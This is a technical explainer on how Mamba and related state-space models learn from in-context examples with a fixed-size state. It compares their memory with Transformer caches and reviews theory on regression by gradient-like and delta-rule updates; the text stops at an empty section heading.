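# How Mamba and other state-space models learn from examples in context with a fixed-size state

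## How a fixed-size state and a growing cache store examples

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. It became widely known through Transformers, the networks behind most large language models. A Transformer keeps a record of every token it has read. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in many experiments, a number or a vector. State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, also read the input one token at a time, but they carry forward only a fixed-size set of numbers, called the state. The state is the same size after ten examples as after ten thousand. The tasks a network can learn with such a memory therefore depend partly on how much information from the examples it has to store.

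Experiments on the question mostly use one prompt format. A prompt lists example inputs x_i, each followed by its label y_i, and ends with a query, an input whose label the network must supply. Given 2, 7, 5, 16, 3, a network that has worked out the rule "three times the input, plus one" answers 10. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, trained models on such prompts, using vectors of 20 numbers as inputs and w·x, the dot product of the input and a hidden vector w, as labels. They drew a new w for every prompt. Training can therefore teach the network a general procedure for estimating w, but the network can learn the w of a test prompt only from that prompt's examples, and it must carry that information in its memory until it reaches the query.

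### Attention and the key-value cache

A Transformer layer computes three vectors from each token: a key, a value and a query vector (which has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt, beyond the name). At position t the layer compares the current query vector q_t with the key k_i of every token up to t and returns a weighted average of the values:

y_t = Σ_i α_i v_i, where α_i = exp(q_t·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j)

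The exponential and the division together make up the softmax, which turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. Any later token may match any earlier key, so the model has to keep all keys and values in a key-value cache. Each token adds one key and one value per layer, and producing the next token takes more computation as the cache grows. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. When the prompt contains examples, the Transformer can therefore wait until the query arrives to select the relevant ones.

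### The state-space recurrence and what Mamba changed

An SSM replaces the cache with a recurrence. In its simplest form it handles one channel, that is, one number x_t per token:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here h_t is the state, a vector of N numbers. The matrix A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the new input enters, and C how the layer reads its output from the state. In S4, an influential SSM from 2022, A, B and C are the same at every step. When the recurrence is unrolled, the input from i steps ago reaches the output with weight C Aⁱ B. This weight depends only on i, so the layer can weight a token by its age but not by its content.

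Gu and Dao built Mamba to remove this restriction. They tested the idea on selective copying, a task in which the model has to reproduce 16 data tokens scattered at random among noise tokens in a 4,096-token sequence. A plain S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy, while a layer whose parameters depended on the input reached 97.0%, or 99.8% inside the full Mamba block.

The dependence on the input enters in three places. B and C become linear functions of the current token, B_t and C_t. So does a positive number Δ_t, the step size, after a smooth function (softplus) has made it positive. The name comes from the origin of SSMs in continuous-time systems, where Δ is the length of time between two readings. A itself stays fixed, but the recurrence uses it only through Δ: the old state is multiplied by exp(Δ_t A), and the new input by a matching factor, (Δ_t A)⁻¹(exp(Δ_t A) − I) Δ_t B_t. For a state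 of one number with A = −1 and B = 1 these factors are e^(−Δ) and 1 − e^(−Δ). Writing g_t for the second gives

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with g_t between 0 and 1. This is the gate of older recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao prove that the selective SSM reduces to it in this case. A large step size pushes g_t towards 1, which wipes the state and writes in the current token. A step size near zero leaves the state as it was.

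In a three-token example, the inputs are 8, −4 and 2, and the state starts at 0. In one run, the gate is ½ for every token, so the model keeps the middle token. In the other, the gate closes on the middle token.

| Token | Input | Gate (token kept) | State | Gate (token discarded) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | ½ | 4 | ½ | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3 |

The final state of 1 is the sum of 8 × ⅛, −4 × ¼ and 2 × ½. When the gate closes on the −4, that term drops out of the sum, and the 8 is multiplied by ¼ instead of ⅛. Skipping a token therefore also means that everything already in the state decays one time fewer. The gate depends only on the current token and, through a component described below, its immediate neighbours, so it can close on a filler word but not on a token that only turns out to be irrelevant later in the prompt.

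The full model has many channels with N numbers each, and B_t and C_t determine which of the N slots it writes to and which it reads. Gu and Dao measured the effect of selectivity in language models with about 350 million parameters, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text (lower is better). Perplexity was 10.93 with no selective parameters, 9.81 with only Δ selective, and 8.71 with Δ, B and C all selective. They also raised N from 1 to 16, which helped much more when B and C were selective, so that the input controlled what was written to the state and read from it. The larger state lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 with selective B and C, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 with constant B and C.

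A Mamba layer also has a short convolution and an output gate. The convolution mixes each token with the few before it, before anything is written to the state. This is especially important for in-context learning, because an input and its label arrive as separate tokens and the recurrence writes one token at a time. Without some mixing beforehand, a single layer cannot write the pairing of an input with its label into the state. The output gate then multiplies what the layer has read from its state by a function of the current token.

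### The matrix form and linear attention

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, simplifies the decay and makes the contents of the state easier to see. It divides the channels into heads, and within a head one number a_t, between 0 and 1, multiplies the whole state. In the notation of Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, the state is a matrix H_t and the layer computes

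H_t = a_t H_(t−1) + x̃_t b_tᵀ

y_t = H_t c_t

The vectors x̃_t, b_t and c_t all come from the current token and its neighbours in the convolution window. The term x̃_t b_tᵀ is an outer product, the matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of x̃_t with an entry of b_t. Each step therefore shrinks the old matrix a little and adds a new one on top. Unrolled, the output is

y_t = Σ_i (a_(i+1) ⋯ a_t) (b_i·c_t) x̃_i

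This is nearly the attention formula. The vector b_i acts as a key, x̃_i as a value and c_t as a query. It has no softmax, and the product of decays gives older tokens less weight. If every decay equals 1, the formula reduces to linear attention, which predates Mamba by several years. Dao and Gu proved the correspondence in general, and the 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* still describes selective SSMs as linear attention with a structured mask.

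The correspondence explains why the softmax needs more memory. Without the softmax, a layer can sum over past tokens before c_t is known, because b_i·c_t is a plain product and the pairs x̃_i b_iᵀ add up to one matrix that serves every later c_t. The exponential exp(q_t·k_i) does not split into a finite list of numbers computed from the key and another computed from the query vector, so a softmax layer must keep the keys themselves. However, the matrix limits how many single items a model can recall, because when the keys b_i of two tokens overlap, reading out one value also brings in some of the other.

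Dao and Gu concede that one decay per head is slightly less expressive than Mamba's separate decays, but they accept this because the new form trains faster and allows a much larger state. Both versions are in use, along with Mamba-3, which revises the discretisation and allows complex-valued states. Close relatives include the RWKV series; RetNet, whose decay does not depend on the input; and DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which update the state by the delta rule. This rule stores only the difference between a new value and what the state already returns for its key. Papers on these models now use S4 mainly as a non-selective comparison. Hybrid models combine these kinds of layers with ordinary softmax attention layers.

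### Memory in numbers

Mamba-2.8B, the largest model Gu and Dao trained, has 64 layers of width 2,560. Each layer doubles the width to 5,120 channels, and each channel stores 16 numbers, so the recurrent state holds 5,120 × 16 × 64 = 5,242,880 numbers. The short convolution has a window of four tokens, so each channel also stores its last three inputs. This adds 983,040 numbers across all layers, nearly a fifth of the size of the recurrent state.

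Its natural counterpart is Pythia-2.8B, an open Transformer trained on the same collection of text. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with 33 layers of width 2,560, which is consistent with 32 attention layers plus the embedding layer. For every token, each attention layer stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each, so the cache grows by 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers per token. It matches the size of Mamba's recurrent state at 32 tokens and exceeds it after that. If Mamba's convolution window is also counted, the sizes match at 38 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the length on which both models were trained, the cache holds 335.5 million numbers, 64 times as many as the recurrent state. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes up about 671 megabytes and the recurrent state about 10.5.

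The SSM therefore has the larger memory on prompts shorter than 32 tokens. Thirty-two tokens hold 16 examples if inputs and labels take one token each, and perhaps one or two if each example is a sentence. The crossing point depends on the design of both models. Many Transformers share keys and values among the parallel heads of a layer, and if 32 heads shared a single key and value, the cache would need 1,024 tokens to match the SSM's state. A Mamba-2 model with the same width and depth and N = 128 has a recurrent state of 41.9 million numbers, as many as the unshared cache holds at 256 tokens. In each case the cache still becomes larger on a long enough prompt, because only the cache keeps growing.

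### What is settled before the query arrives

After reading the last example, the SSM computes its prediction for a query x as F(s, x), where s is its state at that point and F is the trained network with frozen weights. With s fixed, F is a function from queries to predictions, called the implicit model. It plays the same role as a fitted regression line in statistics, but it is never written down explicitly, and its parameters may be spread over millions of state entries. If two prompts produce the same state, the SSM makes the same prediction for any given query, even if their examples differ.

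A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so across all possible prompts the network can express at most 2^b different implicit models. If a task requires more than that, the network must use the wrong one for some prompts, however it is trained.

A Transformer also finishes storing the examples before the query arrives. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the examples' keys and values cannot depend on a query that follows them, and the cache fixes an implicit model just as a state does. But the cache's size b grows with the context, by 2.6 million bits per token for a model of Pythia's shape at 16 bits per number.

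The counting argument shows that a fixed-size state must eventually fail on some tasks, but it doesn't explain why real models fail at ordinary lengths. The recurrent state of Mamba-2.8B holds about 84 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so if every bit were usable, the state could store more than five million tokens word for word. Models lose single items from prompts far shorter than that. The cause must be the update rule, numerical precision, or how well the model learned to use the available space. The argument also assumes that the query comes last. If it came first, the model could keep the query in its state and store only the information relevant to it.

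### How large a summary a task needs

Most tasks do not require a full record of the examples. Statisticians call a summary of data a sufficient statistic if it predicts as well as the data themselves, and its size is the natural measure of how much a state must store for a task.

| Task | Sufficient summary | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of vectors with d entries | Sum and number of examples | d + 1 numbers |
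| Linear regression on d inputs | Σ x_i x_iᵀ and Σ x_i y_i | d(d+1)/2 + d numbers |
| Next symbol in a first-order Markov chain with S symbols | How often each symbol followed each other one, and the current symbol | S² counts and one symbol |
| n arbitrary pairs with V possible labels | The list itself | n pairs, of which the labels alone take n log₂ V bits |

In the regression prompts of Grazzi and colleagues, d = 20, so the summary takes 210 + 20 = 230 numbers, compared with 840 for the 40 raw examples in each training prompt. Given Gaussian noise of known size and a Gaussian prior on w, the best estimate of w is (Σ x_i x_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ x_i y_i, with λ set by the noise and the prior, and no further detail of the examples can improve it. The implicit model is smaller still, since 20 weights describe it completely. But in training these networks have to predict after every example, and the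 current weights alone don't determine how strongly the next example should change them. The other 210 numbers provide that information.

The totals for a mean, a regression and a table of counts all grow by addition, which suits an SSM well because a recurrence with its decay close to 1 adds up its inputs. The averaging gate from the three-token example fits less well, because an exact mean requires the gate to equal 1/t at step t, and a gate that depends only on the current token cannot track t. The model can instead keep a sum and a count and divide at the end. The summary holds a fixed number of values, but a count that may reach T needs about log₂ T bits. That growth is slow enough to ignore in most prompts, though not always in low-precision arithmetic.

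The list of arbitrary pairs is different because no rule connects inputs to labels. The labels of some pairs can't be used to predict the others, so any summary shorter than the list loses some of the labels. A fixed-size state can therefore store only a limited number of these pairs, whatever its update rule.

Some evidence from older kinds of network suggests that the size of the summary matters in practice. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, trained networks to read a set of examples and output a probability distribution over the parameters behind them. They compared a Transformer with two designs that compress the examples into a fixed-size summary: a GRU, a gated recurrent network, and DeepSets, which pools features of the examples. For the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian, where a summary of 101 numbers is enough, the three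 performed about equally, with prediction losses between 102.5 and 102.7 in the setting that used their more flexible family of distributions. For linear regression on 100 inputs, where the summary has 5,150 numbers, the loss was 29.4 for the Transformer, 61.3 for the GRU and 76.4 for DeepSets. This pattern fits the difference in summary size but doesn't prove that size was the cause, since the harder task may also have been harder to train, and a GRU updates its state by a nonlinear rule that no SSM uses.

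### Where an SSM stands among in-context learners

In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) classify systems that learn new tasks from examples. They write every such system as f(x, g(D)), where g turns the examples D into a representation of the task and f combines that representation with the query x. In a parametric learner, f is a fixed formula, such as a linear predictor, and training shapes only g, which has to output the formula's coefficients. An explicit learner trains both functions, so g produces a compact code that f learns to interpret. An implicit learner trains only f and gives it the raw examples. ("Implicit" means something different here than in "implicit model", which all of these systems have once they have received the examples.) Mittal and colleagues class ordinary in-context learning with a Transformer as implicit.

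An SSM fits best in the explicit class because its recurrence computes a fixed-size code without access to the query, its read-out combines that code with the query, and the recurrence and read-out are trained together. If training on regression prompts leads the network to store an estimate of w and apply it linearly, the SSM behaves like a parametric learner, though nothing in its design requires this. The boundary with Transformers is not sharp, because the scheme assigns to g all computation that does not involve the query, which includes much of what goes into a Transformer's cache. The remaining difference is that an SSM's g passes on a code of fixed size.

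The experiments behind the scheme all trained Transformers, so they apply to SSMs only by analogy. The network in each class refined its result over several batches of examples. After ten rounds on linear regression with 100 coefficients, using only the examples, the parametric learner had an error of 0.3, the explicit one 2.4 and the implicit one 4.7. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and labels, the implicit learner did best, misclassifying 9.7%, while the parametric one misclassified 36.6% and the explicit one 88.8%, which is close to guessing. Compressing the examples into a few coefficients helped on regression, where a few coefficients define the task, but hurt on digit classification, which can't be reduced that way.

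The explicit learner's results are more troubling for SSMs. An explicit learner can express anything a parametric learner can, yet it did worse on both tasks. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the code and the function that reads it keep changing together, so each has to adapt to the other. An SSM has to learn to write and read its state under the same conditions.

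## Linear regression: the state as a running estimate of the weights

For regression on 20-dimensional inputs, the sufficient summary takes 230 numbers. The sum of the products y_i x_i, each input vector times its label, takes only 20 and still gives a rough estimate of the weights. Most of the theory about regression in one-layer SSMs concerns this sum.

### Why the layer has to multiply

Every prompt has its own weight vector w, and each label is y = w·x, without noise. Suppose the d entries of each input x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The product y x equals x xᵀ w, and x xᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so the average of y x over many examples approaches w. The layer can then predict the label of a query x_q by taking the dot product of this average and x_q.

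This takes two multiplications, label times input when the layer writes to its state and state times query when it reads. A recurrence with fixed A, B and C performs neither, because its output is a weighted sum of the numbers it has read. On these prompts, no weighted sum does better than always answering 0, since the right answer, w·x_q, is uncorrelated with each number in the prompt. One multiplication alone doesn't help either, because the right answer is also uncorrelated with the entries of y_i x_i and with the product of a query entry and any one earlier input or label. It correlates only with products that include a label, an input and the query together.

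A small case shows what the sum captures and what it misses. Let w = (1, −2).

| Example | Input x | Label y | Product y x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |

The products add up to (0, −3), and their average is (0, −1). Least squares returns (1, −2), the weights that fit all three labels. The average is wrong because of the third example. Its label, −1, is the sum of the two weights, but its product adds −1 to both coordinates, which cancels the contribution of example 1 to the first coordinate. In general, the average equals S w, where S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the prompt. With many Gaussian examples, S is close to the identity matrix, so the average is close to w. But with few examples, the layer would have to correct for S, which requires the other part of the sufficient statistic, Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

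The averaged products are also what one step of gradient descent produces. Take the squared-error loss of a candidate weight vector v:

L(v) = (1/2N) Σ_i (v·x_i − y_i)²

Its gradient is (1/N) Σ_i (v·x_i − y_i) x_i. At v = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i, so a step of size η from zero gives v = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the optimal single layer of linear attention for Gaussian regression prompts computes exactly this step.

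Recurrent networks can learn the same solution. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on prompts of 12 examples, each with three inputs and three outputs. The network was a linear recurrence with multiplicative gates before and after it, and its decays were trainable but did not depend on the input. After training, its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best possible single gradient step. When its prediction was written as a polynomial, almost the only terms were products of label, input and query. Their coefficients were 0.068, the same to two digits as those of the gradient step.

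### An SSM designed to take gradient steps

In *State-space models can learn in-context by gradient descent*, Sushma, Tian and colleagues (2024) first wrote down an SSM whose state accumulates the gradient of the least-squares loss. They then checked whether training would lead to the same weights.

The first construction handles labels that are single numbers. Each token already contains the product x_t y_t, followed by the next input x_(t+1), so the layer only has to add up the products in its state and multiply the total by the next input to produce the output. This performs one mini-batch gradient step from zero weights, using the gradient accumulated over all examples seen so far.

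The second construction handles labels with several entries, and it receives inputs and labels as separate tokens. A window of three tokens, which moves forward two at a time, contains x_t, y_t and x_(t+1). The layer computes

Z_t = Z_(t−1) + y_t x_tᵀ

o_t = (η/N) Z_t x_(t+1)

This is linear attention with the label as the value, the input as the key and the next input as the query. For f inputs and f outputs, the state has f² numbers. The layer needs on the order of f² parameters, far fewer than the f⁴ from translating linear attention into the gated network of Zucchet and colleagues.

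When Sushma and colleagues trained this architecture from random weights, its error was 0.206, against 0.207 for an actual gradient step, and its weights resembled those of the construction. A step of the Newton–Raphson method, which also uses Σ x_i x_iᵀ, did better than the trained single layer, with an error of 0.114 on the same data. When they removed the window, the multiplication at the output, or both, the error rose to 0.414 in all three cases, as one would expect if each multiplication is useless without the other.

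Standard architectures did poorly on the same prompts. Mamba models with one to four layers had errors between 0.413 and 0.539, and the best of them only matched the damaged versions of the purpose-built layer. S5, a non-selective SSM, had an error of 0.426 with either one layer or six. Adding a linear projection to Mamba greatly improved its results, though Sushma and colleagues do not isolate the reason. Mamba learns regression prompts in other experiments, so its failure here reflects the set-up more than the limits of what the architecture can represent. Still, these results show a close match between theory and training only for a layer designed around the theory.

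### Several steps from several layers

A second gradient step starts from the weights W_1 that the first step produced, and its gradient contains the errors W_1 x_i − y_i. Here the order of reading causes a difficulty. W_1 is complete only after the last example, and by then the layer can no longer go back to the earlier inputs to compute their errors. Sushma and colleagues solve this by giving each later layer a second recurrence, which sums x_i x_iᵀ. The update can then use totals alone:

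W_2 = W_1 − (η/N) (W_1 Σ x_i x_iᵀ − Σ y_i x_iᵀ)

From the second layer on, the state therefore contains the whole sufficient statistic for regression. In the three-point example, with η = 1, the estimate moves from (0, −1) to (1/3, −4/3) and then to (5/9, −14/9). Each step after the first removes a third of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches (1, −2), but each step requires its own layer.

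The evidence is weaker for stacked layers than for a single layer. The construction passes a weight matrix from each layer to the next, while an ordinary Mamba layer passes on only its outputs. In the two-layer experiment, the trained network also did better than the hand-built weights, so it was not computing exactly the two gradient steps that Sushma and colleagues had written down. They trained the hand-built version for another 1,000 steps to match the trained network's performance.

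They also propose an extension to nonlinear functions y = g(w·x), in which a feed-forward network converts the accumulated linear gradient into the nonlinear one. This does not work for every g, because the nonlinear gradient is not in general a function of the linear one, so it does not help that, as they argue, such a network can approximate any function. If g is the sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero, even the first gradient step requires the sum of the inputs as well as the sum of y_i x_i, and two prompts can have the same sum of y_i x_i but different sums of inputs. Their experiment avoided this problem because it used a sine for g, which is 0 at zero and has slope 1 there, making the first gradient step the same as in the linear case. A later revision of the paper, listed under Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), describes the extension as limited.

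### What training finds in a Mamba layer

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent finds such weights in a simplified Mamba layer that has the selective recurrence but not the short convolution or the output gate.

In this setup, each token contains an input and its label, so it has d + 1 numbers, one per channel. The query token has a 0 in place of the label, and the layer's prediction is the output of the label channel. This arrangement provides both multiplications. The recurrence in the label channel receives y_l and writes y_l B_l to the state. Since B_l is a linear function of the whole token, y_l B_l contains y_l x_l. The read vector C is a linear function of the query token and supplies x_q for the second multiplication.

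The theorem makes several assumptions. Inputs and regression weights are standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise. The matrix A is −I, and the step size Δ is (ln 2)/N for every token, where N is the number of examples. Training changes only the weights and biases that produce B and C. These weights start at random Gaussian values and the biases at zero, and the learning rate is small. Each channel's state has at least on the order of d² entries, up to logarithmic factors, and N grows at least in proportion to d. Each training step uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts instead of a sample.

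Under these conditions the layer converges, with high probability, to weights for which

h_l = α h_(l−1) + (1 − α) β y_l x_l, with α = exp(−(ln 2)/N)

Here h_l is the state of the label channel after the read weights project it to d numbers, and β is a constant that depends on α and d. The loss, half the expected squared error on the query, is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N).

Most of the proof deals with convergence. The prediction depends on the product of the write and read weights, so the loss is not convex, and training could stall at a point where the layer ignores some of the d inputs. Jiang and colleagues show that a random start avoids these points and that the product approaches a multiple of the identity matrix at an exponential rate. In simulations with d = 4 and 50 examples, the trained product was close to diagonal, and the direction of the projected state moved towards w as the layer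 read more examples. The large state seems necessary for the proof but not for the task. With d = 4, 30 examples and only eight state entries per channel, the average loss was 0.293, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.295.

### A moving average of products

Jiang and colleagues call this update a variant of online gradient descent, the method that corrects the weights after every example. On the squared loss, however, the online update is

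h_l = h_(l−1) + η (y_l − h_(l−1)·x_l) x_l

The bracket is the prediction error, so the weights don't change if they already predict the label. The trained Mamba layer has no such term. It moves its state towards β y_l x_l regardless of what the state would have predicted. Suppose the state already equals the true weights (1, −2) and the next example is (1, 1) with label −1. The online method doesn't change the state, because the prediction is correct. With β = 1 and a step of 0.2, the Mamba rule moves it to (0.6, −1.8). The Mamba rule follows the gradient of the squared distance between the state and β y_l x_l, and minimising this distance over many examples gives an average of the β y_l x_l vectors. Delta-rule models such as DeltaNet include the prediction error in their updates.

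The decay is an assumption too. Since α^N = ½, the oldest of 40 examples has 51% of the weight of the newest. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) prove in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* that equal weights are optimal when examples are independent and follow the same distribution, so a layer with a trainable decay would gain nothing by forgetting on this task. To justify the constant step size, Jiang and colleagues trained the weights that make Δ depend on the token. The norm of these weights fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs, and by then it was falling slowly. This supports a step size that hardly varies between tokens, but it does not determine its value.

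In the three-point example, the decay changes the sign of a weight. With N = 3 and d = 2, α is 0.79, and the layer estimates the weights as about (−0.08, −0.52). The first coordinate is negative because the decay makes the misleading third example count for more than the first. Both coordinates are also too small in magnitude because the layer has learned to shrink its estimates when it has few examples. The best linear attention layer does the same, and its estimate is (0, −0.5).

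### How good the estimate is

Grazzi and colleagues use prompts with d = 20 and N = 40, for which the loss bound is 3 × 20 × 21 / 80 = 15.75. Always answering 0 gives a loss of 10. The bound falls below 10 only when N exceeds 3(d + 1) = 63, so with 40 examples it does not show that the layer has learned anything. Jiang and colleagues also derive the exact loss, and Li and colleagues give the corresponding formula for linear attention.

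| Predictor, d = 20, N = 40 | Half the expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Upper bound of Jiang and colleagues | 15.75 |
| Always 0 | 10 |
| Mamba layer of the theorem, exact | 3.53 |
| Best single layer of linear attention | 3.44 |
| Least squares | 0 |

The layer learns, and the decay raises its loss only slightly, to that of an undecayed average over 38.5 examples instead of 40. The decay would raise the loss more on prompts longer than those it was set for. With α fixed at its value for 40 examples, the average is never more precise than an equally weighted average of about 115 examples, however long the prompt.

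Both one-layer predictors do far worse than least squares. Without noise, 20 independent examples determine 20 weights exactly, but the Mamba layer would need about 2,160 examples to reduce its loss to 1% of the loss from always answering 0. The theorem therefore cannot explain how deep Mamba models match least squares on prompts of 40 examples. Those models must use more than the averaged products, whether through several correction steps, the stored Σ x_i x_iᵀ or some other method. Zucchet and colleagues found that nonlinear recurrent networks with enough parameters also beat one gradient step, and that the GRU, which cannot reproduce linear attention, did best.

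### Comparison with a Transformer's gradient step

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers learn regression by different mechanisms. They say a Transformer processes all examples together and takes one gradient step, with a weight of about 1/N on each product, while Mamba updates an estimate example by example. But their Transformer is a single layer of linear attention, whose state is also a running sum. After the last example, both layers have computed a weighted sum of y_i x_i, with equal weights in linear attention and weights that vary by a factor of two in Mamba. Li and colleagues treat both as one gradient step, with or without weights on the samples. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison at d = 10, the two had similar losses, with 2.67 for Mamba and 2.62 for linear attention after 10 examples, and 0.70 and 0.68 after 70.

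Neither result describes a full Transformer. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same one-step construction for linear attention and warns that practical Transformers violate its assumptions, including the assumption that there is no softmax. A softmax layer can weight each example by its similarity to the query, but a running sum of y_i x_i cannot. The results of Jiang and colleagues show that a selective SSM can match linear attention on regression, where the two have the same kind of memory. They are little evidence of how Mamba compares with softmax attention.

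### Selection or multiplicative gates

Jiang and colleagues also argue that selection is essential. S4 applies the same coefficients to the tokens in every prompt, so the coefficients cannot adapt to a new w, and they conclude that S4 "cannot truly learn in-context". This is correct for a bare S4 layer on regression prompts because, as explained above, a fixed weighted sum does no better than answering 0. But it does not show that a model needs selective parameters.

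H3, an SSM that predates Mamba, is a counterexample. Its recurrence has fixed parameters, but the layer multiplies keys by values before the recurrence and multiplies the result by a query vector after it. Li and colleagues prove that on independent examples, H3's lowest achievable loss equals that of linear attention. They also trained single layers of both kinds with d = 20, and the losses followed the theoretical curve. These losses were the best of 20 training runs, so a typical run may do worse. H3 did better than linear attention when w drifted during the prompt, because its fixed filter can emphasise recent examples. The recurrence used by Sushma and colleagues also has no selective decay.

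Jiang and colleagues object to that last case. They suggest that the layer's ability may come from a built-in Transformer component, since Sushma and colleagues describe the layer as an SSM with local self-attention. Sushma and colleagues did use that phrase in the abstract of their first version, but they wrote of multiplicative gating in the February 2025 revision. Under either name, the window covers only one example and the next input. The layer keeps everything it retains about earlier examples in its fixed-size state, so the window cannot be serving as a key-value cache.

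The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Mamba's selection is partly a form of multiplicative gating. Zucchet and colleagues point out that when B_t depends on the input and also multiplies it, the layer computes a product of two functions of the token. Jiang and colleagues rely on this product but use a step size that doesn't depend on the token, so their theorem uses selective B and C but not selective decay, the part of Mamba that lets it skip tokens or erase its state. Multiplications outside the recurrence can also form these products. Zucchet and colleagues show that two stacked recurrent layers with fixed decays can reproduce linear attention if each has a multiplicative gate at its output, because the first layer's gate forms the products that the second layer accumulates.

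How much multiplication a model needs also depends on the task. In *HiPPO-Prophecy*, Joseph, Liniger and Haefeli construct linear SSMs that predict the next state of a dynamical system from its earlier states, with no change to their weights. These SSMs approximate the signal's derivative, which a fixed weighted sum of recent values can estimate. Regression is harder for a linear recurrence because the relation between input and label changes from prompt to prompt. The layer can detect that relation only by multiplying the input by the label, so it needs both at the same moment. Jiang and colleagues supply both in a single token, while Sushma and colleagues either put the product into the prompt or use a window, which serves the same purpose as Mamba's short convolution.

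## Update rules that move the state closer to the least-squares solution

How far the next example should move a regression's weights depends on how much evidence they are based on, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Suppose the regression has a single input. One prompt contains one example, with input 1 and label 2. Another contains a hundred noisy examples, all with input 1, whose labels average 2. The least-squares weight is 2 in both. If the next example has input 1 and label 4, the weight should move to 3 in the first prompt and to about 2.02 in the second.

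With one input, the sum of squared inputs is enough to distinguish these prompts. With d inputs, a prompt may determine the weights well in one direction and hardly at all in another. Recording this requires the symmetric matrix Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries. At d = 20, these make up 210 of the 230 numbers in the full summary. Recent recurrent layers differ largely in how they handle this matrix.

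### Which regression problem the state solves

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, put these layers into one notation. A layer receives pairs of keys k_i and values v_i and looks for a function m, its memory, that returns v_i when given k_i. It does so by reducing

½ Σ_i γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

and its output is m(q_t), the memory applied to the current query vector. A designer chooses the weights γ_i, the family of functions that m may come from, and the method of minimisation. In a regression prompt the keys are the inputs and the values are the labels. In a language model, trained projections produce both from the tokens, so training decides what the layer regresses on what.

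If m is a matrix M, all weights are equal and the keys span the whole space, the exact solution is

M_t = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

Linear attention keeps the first factor and replaces the second with the identity matrix. Mamba-2 does the same, with weights that decay over time. Wang and colleagues point out that linear attention is therefore an optimal linear memory only when the keys are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length 1). The number of such keys can't exceed the number of entries in a key.

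### Correcting the error on the latest example

DeltaNet avoids the matrix inverse by taking one gradient step per token, on the squared error of the newest pair alone:

M_t = M_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − M_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

For a single label, the updated state is h + η(y − h·x)x. This is the online rule that the trained Mamba layer in the previous section did not follow. The state is no larger than in linear attention. In the three-point example with η = 1, the result depends on the order of the points.

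| Examples read | Weights, order 1, 2, 3 | Weights, order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Three | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

In the original order, the rule reaches the true weights after two examples because the first two inputs are orthonormal. The third example then produces no error, so the weights don't change. In the other order, the input (1, 1) comes second. It is not orthogonal to (1, 0), so after the rule corrects its error, the weights no longer fit the first example, and no later example restores that fit.

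Part of the problem is that a step size of 1 overshoots for the input (1, 1), which has squared length 2. Dividing the step by the input's squared length gives the rule engineers call normalised least mean squares. It ends at (0, −2), which is closer but still predicts 0 for the first example, whose label is 1. Each normalised step removes the part of the weight error that lies along the current input. If that input overlaps with an earlier one, the step also puts back some of the error along the earlier input.

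Even so, the normalised delta rule does much better than a plain sum. With Gaussian inputs and no noise, each normalised step removes on average 1/d of the squared weight error. For d = 20, 40 examples leave 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13 of the error, which is a loss of 1.29 on the scale where always answering 0 gives a loss of 10. The best single layer of linear attention has a loss of 3.44. To reach 1% of the initial loss, the normalised delta rule needs about 90 examples, the Mamba layer of Jiang and colleagues about 2,160, and least squares 20. Noise narrows the advantage, because a full step fits the latest label along with its noise. Least squares takes smaller steps as examples accumulate, but β_t can't shrink in this way because it depends on the current token and doesn't track the number of examples.

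DeltaNet also has no quick way to clear its state when the topic changes. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced, adds Mamba-2's decay α_t:

M_t = α_t M_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

An α_t near 0 erases the state, and an α_t of 1 gives the delta rule. Wang and colleagues show that, after a change of variables, this update is the same gradient step on a loss that penalizes large weights.

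### Carrying the input covariance as well

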